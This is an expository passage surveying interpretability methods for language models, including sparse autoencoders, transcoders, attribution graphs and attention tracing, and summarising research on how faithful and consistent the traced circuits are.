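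Their first premise is that activations carry structure from the data that the model doesn't use. An activation is a transformed version of the input, so patterns in the text can survive in it even if no later layer depends on them. The weekday circle is a real example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the circle also represented the time of day. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the shift but found that phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activation about as far. Moving the activation up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle shifted it by one to two hours. Heap and colleagues' finding that latents from random networks can be as easy to interpret as those from trained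 ones also supports this premise.

The second premise is the familiar one that the autoencoder's loss ignores what later layers do with an activation.

Third, even if the model uses what the activations contain, the sparsest description may divide it up differently from the model. Chughtai and Bushnaq give the example of ten neurons that together approximate x², where later layers read only one combination of the neurons. In a simpler version, two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and later layers read only their sum, |x|. The activation is (3, 0) for x = 3 and (0, 3) for x = −3. The sparsest dictionary has one latent for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. Both are easy to label, and together they reconstruct every activation perfectly. But later layers read only the direction (1, 1), so they don't distinguish positive from negative. That direction can't be identified from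 the activations alone.

If these premises hold, a sparse and accurate description of the activations does not necessarily identify the parts the model uses to compute, and a circuit built from that description may look more complicated than the real computation. Chughtai and Bushnaq recommend using information about the rest of the network to choose the decomposition, for instance by including several layers or by decomposing the weights instead of the activations.

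One commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* pointed out that researchers can change a representation and check whether the output changes as expected, which would expose patterns that the model ignores. The authors replied that this gives some evidence but can't distinguish a feature of the model from a direction close to it. The |x| example shows another limit. Ablating either latent changes the output, so both appear to matter. Researchers would have to swap (3, 0) for (0, 3) and see no change to learn that the later layers treat them alike.

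Another reader argued that a dictionary is valuable if it translates the model's concepts into human ones, even if it divides them differently from the model. For example, someone with latents for red squares and red circles can add up their effects to get the effect of red. The authors answered that the raw neurons would do just as well by this standard, since they contain the same information without any error. The reader replied that people can't read the neurons. The reader's argument is a good defence of using dictionaries to find out what a model represents, but a weaker defence of using them to find circuits, because there researchers want to know how the model itself is divided into parts.

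A third reader doubted that weights alone would be enough to judge whether a model is safe. Someone could know every weight of a classifier and still need to know what its categories stand for in the data.

The paper acknowledges that its argument is "not a knockdown argument" and that standard transcoders have similar problems. The argument also doesn't show how often dictionaries misrepresent the model's own parts.

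### Interpretable latents with no effect

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) looked for such errors in models whose task is fully known. They trained small two-layer transformers on three artificial languages: matching brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. More than 99% of what the models generated was valid. The autoencoders took the first layer's output as input.

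In the arithmetic language, operators come before their arguments, so a model has to track how many expressions are still missing. The count starts at 1. An operator with m arguments raises it by m − 1, and a digit lowers it by 1. After a two-argument operator and one digit, for example, the count is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and one more expression completes the sequence. Menon and colleagues found a latent that fired exactly when the count was 1.

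If the model used this latent to decide when to stop, clamping it should make sequences too short or too long. In the paper's listed examples, sequences that needed 1, 2, 4 or 8 more expressions always received exactly that many, whether the latent was clamped to its largest absolute value, the negative of that value or zero. Clamping a latent for adjectives in the English model likewise had almost no effect on the share of adjectives or on whether the sentences were grammatical.

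The arithmetic model must track the count to complete the sequences. The second layer may read the count from other directions, or several latents may jointly encode it, so that the others still carry it when one is clamped. The result shows that a latent can match an important quantity perfectly and still have no visible effect on the output, but given these possibilities, it doesn't show that the autoencoder missed the count altogether.

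These models are tiny, and Menon and colleagues' autoencoders were very sensitive to training choices. With TopK autoencoders on the arithmetic language, the share of valid outputs after inserting the reconstruction into the model ranged from 0% to 99.9%, depending on how the data was normalised. In larger language models, Cho and colleagues found that removing latents for single words usually lowered those words' scores, so the lack of any effect is not the general rule.

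Menon and colleagues suggest adding a term to the training loss that favours latents that affect the output. The term uses properties shared by tokens in the same sequence. In their small models, this often produced latents that were both interpretable and able to change the output.

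## How are circuits traced through learned features?

To trace a circuit through latents, researchers need to know how the latents at one point in a model produce those at the next. An MLP layer usually lies between the two points, and a sparse autoencoder does not explain what that layer does. Each latent's direction typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

Tracing circuits through an MLP is difficult because one latent's effect on a neuron can depend on another latent. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where a and b are the values of two latents before the MLP. If both are 1, the neuron's output is 0.5, and a small change in a changes the output by the same amount. If a is 1 and b is 0, the output is zero and a small change in a has no effect. Each result is correct for its own input, but averaging them over many texts gives a single number that hides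 the rule that both latents must be active.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives a more realistic example. Patching on one text might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates some latent after the MLP. Researchers would still not know whether English surnames also activate that later latent, or whether the Polish surname latent sometimes fires without activating it.

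### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced connections only on particular inputs. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They treated each latent's value and the reconstruction errors as nodes in the model's computation. Including the errors makes the full graph compute exactly what the model does. But each error node is a whole vector that nobody can label, and in these autoencoders the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

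The main test was subject-verb agreement. Marks and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how much more likely the model was to predict "are" than "is". For each node, they estimated the effect of activation patching between the two prompts. A first-order estimate was too low in the earliest layers, so they used gradients from ten points between the node's two values. They kept the nodes whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold, then selected the edges in a similar way.

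To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the preference for the right verb, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with every node averaged. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Marks and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't quite fair, because one error node can carry far more information than one neuron. Performance fell severely when they removed the error nodes of the residual stream. On the other hand, ablating just a few of the circuit's nodes destroyed performance even with every error node in place. The latents therefore matter a great deal, but they don't do the task alone.

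Marks and colleagues examined, node by node, a circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer. The circuit has two paths. One detects whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promotes matching verbs. The other uses latents that detect the boundaries of the relative clause to move that information to the end of the clause. This is a plausible algorithm, and the circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" overlaps with it considerably. But the researchers had to raise the threshold to keep the circuit small enough to label. The resulting 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

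An incomplete circuit can evidently still be useful for editing a model. The same paper includes Marks's example of a good use for autoencoders, a classifier that confused profession with gender. Removing the latents that a person judged irrelevant to profession raised the classifier's accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%.

### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder handles the nonlinear layer by imitating it. It has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but its target is the MLP's output instead of its own input:

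loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ f_i

In the example with one neuron, a transcoder latent can have the score a + b − 1.5 and fire when this is positive. The connection from a to the score is then always 1, whatever b is, because the nonlinearity now sits inside the latent. More generally, a latent i in an earlier layer contributes

f_i × (d_i · w_j)

to the score of latent j in a later layer, where d_i is the decoder direction of the first and w_j the encoder direction of the second. The value f_i depends on the text. The dot product depends only on the weights, so researchers can read it off without running the model.

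Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to interpret latents without example texts. They compared a latent's encoder direction with the vector of every token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. For one latent, the best matches included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", which suggests it responds to Polish and similar surnames. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 autoencoder latents. Transcoders also did at least as well as autoencoders at balancing sparsity against damage to the model's predictions.

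*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* describes a related method that combines transcoders with autoencoders. This makes the paths through MLPs and through the copying part of attention heads strictly linear, so causal effects can be calculated without gradient approximations.

The drawback of a transcoder is that it replaces part of the model, whereas an ordinary autoencoder leaves the original MLP in place. If the transcoder is not mechanistically faithful, a circuit built from its weights describes the transcoder better than it describes the model.

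### Sharing latents across layers

If each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept can appear many times along one path. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Circuit Tracing* that this happens because the residual stream in many models grows from layer to layer. The model therefore has to keep amplifying old information so that new information doesn't drown it out, and each round of amplification can add another latent to the circuit.

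Crosscoders avoid such repetition by sharing latents among several layers. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied this idea to transcoders. In their cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_d^{k→ℓ} f_k,

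where f_k holds the latent values at layer k. Training adds up the squared errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty.

One prompt asks the model to match Copenhagen with its country, as Zagreb is matched with Croatia. Per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced this chain with latents in the first layer and shortened the average path from the prompt to the output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the per-layer graph also contained latents for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other over several layers, and these interactions were missing from the cross-layer graph. If the original model has such interactions, the cross-layer graph is less faithful to it.

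Training cross-layer transcoders also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. They estimate over 3,800 hours for one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B.

### From the replacement model to the graph

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP with the cross-layer transcoder's output and call the result the replacement model. In a test on an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with 10 million latents had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the prompts. The team chose prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, a model that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

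For each prompt they therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version, and add these differences back as constant error terms. They also record where each attention head attended and the factors by which normalisation rescaled the residual stream before each block, and hold both fixed. The local model then gives exactly the original's output on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this agreement, so it is not evidence that the mechanism is right.

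With these parts frozen, everything between two latents is linear. An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the likely output tokens. The edge from latent s to latent t is

A(s→t) = f_s × Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ w_t.

Here ℓ runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads, and d_{s,ℓ} is the decoder direction for layer ℓ. The matrix J_ℓ collects all the routes from layer ℓ to the position and layer of t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose s has the value 4, a single head connects the two positions with attention weight 0.6, and the head's copying matrices turn d_s into a vector whose dot product with w_t is 0.5. The edge is then 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2. The score of t is the sum of its incoming edges.

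Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. For every node, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the incoming edges and rescale them to sum to 1. If an output token receives 3 from one latent and −1 from another, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If the first latent gets half of its input from a token in the prompt, that token has an influence of 0.375 along this path. With the shares in a matrix A, the sum over all paths is

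B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because the method ignores whether an influence is positive or negative, it can also keep latents that work against the model's answer.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. In one graph for a sentence from a patent document, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens, compared with 37% when using per-layer transcoders.

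Researchers then label the remaining latents and group those that seem to play the same role. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they test its main claims on the original model. They multiply a group's values by a factor, often negative, and change the MLP outputs over a range of layers to match. They then run the remaining layers with those outputs held fixed, usually with the original attention pattern. The direct effects are nearly certain to agree with the graph because they follow from the same fixed weights, so the informative part of the test is whether the later steps occur. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A should also weaken C and change the output as expected.

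### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could first identify the state as Texas, or it could have learned to associate Dallas and capitals directly with Austin.

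In the graph, latents for "Dallas", and to a lesser extent latents for "state", activate a group of latents related to Texas. Latents for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. Both groups raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through a "say Austin" group that promotes that word. Besides this two-step route through Texas, the graph contains a shortcut, a direct edge from "Dallas" to the "say Austin" group.

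The researchers grouped the latents as a simplification. The Texas group contains latents for narrower subjects, such as Texas law and government, which together represent the state on this prompt, and it has no single latent for Texas itself.

The original model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. When Lindsey and colleagues set the "Dallas" group to −2 times its usual values, the Texas group weakened but the "say a capital" group hardly changed. The model now favoured other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group instead, the model continued with words that aren't capitals.

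They then suppressed the Texas group and activated latents from similar prompts about other places:

| Group added | Multiplier | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

These swaps are strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento. They don't show how much the model normally relies on this step compared with the shortcut. Setting latents to negative values does more than remove them, and swapping in places that aren't US states required a much stronger intervention.

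The method can also reveal steps that researchers don't expect. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to write a rhyming couplet word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. But at the line break before the second line, they found active latents for "rabbit" and "habit", both possible rhymes for "grab it". When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". They found such latents in about half of the poems they examined.

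Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making these graphs on open models. Researchers from several organisations have since published replications and extensions through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and graphs.

### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and their graphs still capture only a small part of what the model does. The method handled prompts of up to about a hundred tokens and, like most circuit discovery methods, explained only one output token at a time. Understanding one graph could take a researcher more than an hour.

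Circuits are hard to trace on unusual text because the transcoder reconstructs it badly. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. They couldn't trace the source of the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

The graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that by default make it more likely to say it can't answer a question, and latents for familiar names suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism only by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin. Without a suitable comparison, it is hard to tell which of the millions of inactive latents matter.

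Feature splitting also affects the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders made the latents more specific. Grouping latents by hand helps on one prompt, but another prompt may activate different members of the group.

The fixed weights between transcoder latents were expected to give a view beyond single prompts, but so far they do so mainly in narrow domains. Ameisen and colleagues found clear connections that hold across all two-digit additions. For example, latents that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from latents for adding final digits such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8. Separate latents estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the approximate size but changing the last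 digit.

Over ordinary text, many large weights between latents seem to be accidental. With millions of directions in one residual stream, some overlap even though their latents never fire together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected latents that never fired together. Weighting each connection by how often its latents fire together makes the connections easier to interpret, but it discards important inhibitory ones, because a latent that reliably silences another will never fire with it.

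### Tracing why a head attends where it does

The most serious omission is how attention patterns are formed. An attribution graph includes the information that attention heads carry between positions, but it treats their attention patterns as given. For example, the model completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't explain why the heads attended to that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model copied "B" from the correct option but not how it selected that option.

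Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to answer such questions. If we write the activations at the query and key positions as sums of latents, a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j f_i(query) f_j(key) (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms with biases and errors

W_QK combines the attention head's query and key matrices. If a query latent has the value 2, a key latent has the value 3, and the strength of their connection through W_QK is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. With a hundred active latents at each position there are 10,000 pairs, and researchers rank them by the size of their contribution and read the largest.

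Researchers also need to know which attention heads carry each edge. Working this out quickly becomes impractical for transcoder latents several layers apart. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through each layer by any head or stay in the residual stream, which gives 13⁵, or more than 370,000, combinations over five layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore returned to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. With latents at every layer, each edge spans one layer, and they can calculate each head's share of it. This brings back the original problem that the effects through MLPs are gradient estimates that hold only for one prompt. They had also tried replacing attention layers or adding dictionaries for attention outputs, but errors built up and dominated the graphs.

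In the "Aunt Sally" example, heads at the first "Sally" copy the information that the preceding word was "Aunt", which activates latents for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed these latents from the keys of the most relevant 3–10% of heads, without changing the information that the heads copy. The model then produced generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to change many heads at once, probably because others compensate when one stops attending.

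For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" latents at the correct option. The model's choice changed when the researchers suppressed these latents at that option and added them to another. It is less clear how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscure some of the inputs to these latents.

When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model seemed to check directly whether the colour fit, rather than first working out the banana's colour and then comparing. One set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appear to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. A graph with frozen attention would miss this mechanism, because both answers draw on much the same latents at "banana" and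 differ in which heads carry them.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem by splitting the joint space of queries and keys into interpretable, low-dimensional parts. A head's attention score is high when a query and a key align in one of these parts.

Explaining an attention score doesn't fully explain where a head attends, because positions compete for attention. A position with a score of 5 gets most of the attention if the other positions score 1, but very little if one of them scores 10. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions to the score at every position, including negative contributions, but they have to search by hand for the ones that kept the head from attending elsewhere.

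## Do the traced circuits hold up when they are tested?

A circuit can reproduce a model's output without predicting what happens when researchers change something inside the model. Even a circuit that does both on one prompt can fail on another. Attribution graphs match the model's output automatically because they include error terms. Matching the output without error terms is a real test of a transcoder, but a transcoder that passes may still use a different computation from the model's.

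### The right output by a different computation

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example of this that is small enough to inspect. The model to be imitated takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two neurons per coordinate:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these two latents for each coordinate. Olah then added a fixed input p, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, and let it make up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that fires on p and writes p. Its contribution to the output is

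p · ReLU(λ p·x − b),

where λ and b are learned numbers. The model itself doesn't treat p differently from any other input. The extra latent exists because of the sparsity penalty: the ordinary solution needs three active latents to handle p, and this one does it alone. The ordinary latents for those three coordinates also shifted so that they stayed off on p.

Suppose that λ = 1 and b = 2, and that the extra latent alone handles inputs close to p. On p, the latent's value is 3 − 2 = 1, so it correctly writes 1 in each of the three coordinates. If the first coordinate of the input drops to 0.8, the model outputs (0.8, 1, 1) in these coordinates, but the latent's value drops to 0.8, so the transcoder outputs (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). A circuit built from this transcoder would show the first coordinate influencing the other two, which never happens in the model.

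The Jacobian is the matrix of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's, which removed the extra latent but left some of the ordinary ones slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty with latents that are barely active but have steep gradients, and an exact match may not be desirable in a model with superposition. The example shows that a sparse transcoder can be unfaithful, but not that this is common in language models. Language models may well memorise repeated text themselves, in which case a latent for that text would be faithful.

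With one transcoder per layer, each step has to match the model's intermediate result, which limits how far the transcoders' computation can diverge from the model's. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because a latent in an early layer can directly supply part of a later layer's output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) tests this on a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 only if a is 1 and b is −1. The second layer has one neuron, which adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

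The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs on all 16 possible inputs without activating any latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer formed a lookup table that included the final answer. Per-layer transcoders reconstructed the outputs equally well and kept the second step of the computation.

The loss favours the shortcut because an active latent can write to more layers with little increase in the sparsity penalty. A common version of the penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all the latent's decoder vectors end to end. Writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one only doubles that length, while using four separate latents would quadruple the penalty.

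Lange and colleagues found signs of the same tendency in real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in a matching way had similar numbers in every layer. They also compared graphs from the two kinds of transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, using a passage of the MIT software licence where the next word is "sell". The per-layer graph included latents for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart and mostly linked the answer to latents for individual tokens, as if the model had memorised the text.

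Nobody knows which account of the licence is correct, and Lange and colleagues accept that the intermediate step might be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. But the verb latents also fired on other lists of verbs, and steering them changed the model's continuation of a made-up licence from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing". This makes the per-layer account more plausible. The proposed remedy is to penalise each decoder vector separately. One reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were spread over the layers.

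Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested giving the toy network numbers other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers liked the idea but replied that two different ways of multiplying can give the same output for every input. The difference between them still matters to someone who wants to know whether a model reasons in steps or looks up an answer.

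### Predicting the effects of interventions

Ameisen and colleagues checked how well their attribution graphs predict the effects of interventions on the original model. The estimated influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew with each further layer, and the sizes of the effects became much less accurate than their directions.

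The graphs are therefore least reliable for long chains of steps, which researchers often most want to explain. The successful interventions in the case studies are also less precise than the graphs, because Ameisen and colleagues typically changed whole groups of latents and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The results support the main steps of a mechanism but not the strength of each edge.

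Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied one source of error in detail. When the latents come from TopK autoencoders, a standard graph estimates how an intervention changes the scores of the active latents but assumes that the same latents stay active. Suppose that k = 2, the scores are 5, 3 and 2.9, and an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2:

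| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 5 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Value before | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Score after | 5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Value after, with the old selection | 5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| True value after | 5 | 0 | 2.9 |

A change of 0.2 in one score makes two values jump by about 3. Li measures a prediction's error as the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true change, so predicting no change gives an error of 1. In this example, the standard graph predicts the change in the score exactly but still has an error of 0.97.

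Such changes in the selection are common. Li used five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, each covering two neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. When it did, the latents that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change. Reducing a latent by only 10% still changed the selection in about 20–25% of cases.

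The remedy is to apply the estimated change to every score, including those of inactive latents, and then select the top k again. On the main pair, from Pythia-70M, this cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. For a pair of ReLU autoencoders, the error was only 0.075 without this correction, because a ReLU latent that switches on starts from a value near zero. The problem is therefore much worse with TopK. JumpReLU may well have it too, because its latents also jump when they cross their thresholds, but Li didn't test it.

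Li's corrected graph did slightly worse than the standard graph when he removed all 16 active latents at once. It was also slower than rerunning the layer for the 48 interventions he timed at one position on a data-centre GPU. Rerunning the layer gives the exact new values, so anyone who needs only those values doesn't need the corrected graph.

The corrected graph predicted the latents better than the standard graph, but it was worse at predicting the model's behaviour. Li inserted the predicted latent values into Pythia-70M and measured how well they reproduced an intervention's effect on subject-verb agreement. The average error was 0.285 for the corrected graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no effect gave an error of 0.237.

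The example with three latents shows how this can happen. If latents 2 and 3 have perpendicular directions, swapping one for the other moves the reconstruction by about 4.2, even if the activation has barely moved. The reconstruction error must then change by almost as much in the opposite direction. Li's test kept the error at its old value, so nothing cancelled the shift in the reconstruction. The standard graph was wrong about the latents, but it came closer to what the model did because it left the swap out.

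This result comes from one task and one pair of autoencoders in a very small model, and Li leaves open whether better predictions of the latents lead to more faithful circuits. But it shows that a latent can switch on or off mostly because of how the autoencoder divides up an activation, with little change in the model. Researchers therefore need to check the model's output as well as whether a downstream latent responds as the graph predicts.

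The selection also affects how well graphs agree between training runs. Li trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds and described each direction from one run as a combination of a few directions from the other. With these combinations, the second run's graph could reproduce 85% of the first run's, measured by the squared size of its entries, if it kept the inactive latents, but only 47% if it kept just the active ones. Restoring the tenth of the inactive latents closest to being selected recovered about three quarters of the loss.

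Two runs therefore give more similar accounts of how the model computes than their active latents suggest. Paulo and Belrose paired latents one-to-one, which hides some of this similarity. When Li used one-to-one pairs to transfer complete graphs, the pairs reproduced only 22%, compared with 57% for the combinations.

### Other prompts and other tasks

If a circuit explains how a model does a task, much of it should recur from one example to the next, and removing it should hurt the model's performance on that task more than on others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties consistency and specificity. They tested for both on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters.

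A prompt's circuit is the 10% of the model's parts with the highest attribution scores on that prompt. A task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in the circuits of at least half of its 1,000 prompts. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers. Specificity is the drop in accuracy on a task from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks.

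When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the median consistency was 88.6%, but the specificity was only 0.7 percentage points. Ablating the addition circuit, say, did about as much harm to other tasks as ablating their own circuits. With single neurons the pattern reversed, with a consistency of 3.9% and a specificity of 29.4 points. Li and Subramani tested latents only in Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders on the residual stream:

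| Parts of the circuit | Consistency | Specificity (share of original accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The latents were about as specific as neurons and only somewhat more consistent, and most of that advantage came from addition. Their circuits were much smaller, though, averaging 226 latents compared with 2,242 neurons. Dictionaries four times as large did not change the latents' consistency much, so feature splitting at that scale doesn't seem to explain why it is low.

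When a model had to complete a sentence with one of two names, ablating the 256 latents that recurred across prompts left its accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's highest-scoring latents made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that identify the name differ from prompt to prompt. A circuit built only from recurring latents would therefore miss the ones that identify the name.

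Low consistency is sometimes expected, because two science questions require different facts, and a good explanation of each should involve some different latents. High overlap between tasks could likewise reflect components that every task needs. The disagreement between attribution methods is more worrying. Two methods gave quite different circuits for the same task, with an overlap of 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks, where 1 means identical. One of these methods gave circuits for different tasks that overlapped more, at 0.56.

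Different circuits can still do the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched five Pythia models for copying circuits, using prompts with either common or rare tokens. The 75 circuits they found looked specialised for token frequency, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers that used two separate rules, so they weren't simply too weak to find one. However, the Pythia circuits connect heads and MLP blocks, and the study didn't test for specialisation among latents.

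They also found that a lenient test can make a circuit look much better than it is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected part, including those the search rejected. Doing so raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Some of the variation in graphs made of latents comes from pruning. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same attribution graphs with nine combinations of thresholds. For Gemma 2 2B, the average overlap between two versions of a graph was only 0.33. The edges that survived all nine settings formed a core about 40 times smaller than all the versions combined. Parekh then replaced the values of the core's latents with their values from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards that answer 57% as far as replacing all the latents in the combined versions did. Replacing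 an equal number of random latents moved it 20% as far. The core therefore seems to matter to the model's output, at least on the short factual prompts in the study.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) gives a general reason for such instability. Researchers estimate importance scores from a limited set of prompts and then apply a cutoff, so small fluctuations in the scores produce different circuits. Some variation is real, though, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found under different reasonable choices are still more similar to each other than random circuits of the same size are.

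### From single prompts to the whole model

A 2026 study found that a circuit can explain little even on the prompt it was traced on. The researchers applied the gradient method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* to GPT-2 small, using a version that works on any text without a chosen task or a contrasting prompt. For each of five prompts, they examined the latent with the largest effect just before the output.

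Only two of these latents clearly matched the model's top prediction. One promoted a closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C", and the other promoted "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For a prompt about a basketball player called Michael, the latent promoted various surnames that go with Michael, which only partly explains why the model chose "Jordan". The circuits quickly became hard to interpret further back. The strongest inputs to both matching latents included one for casual exclamations and others with no clear meaning.

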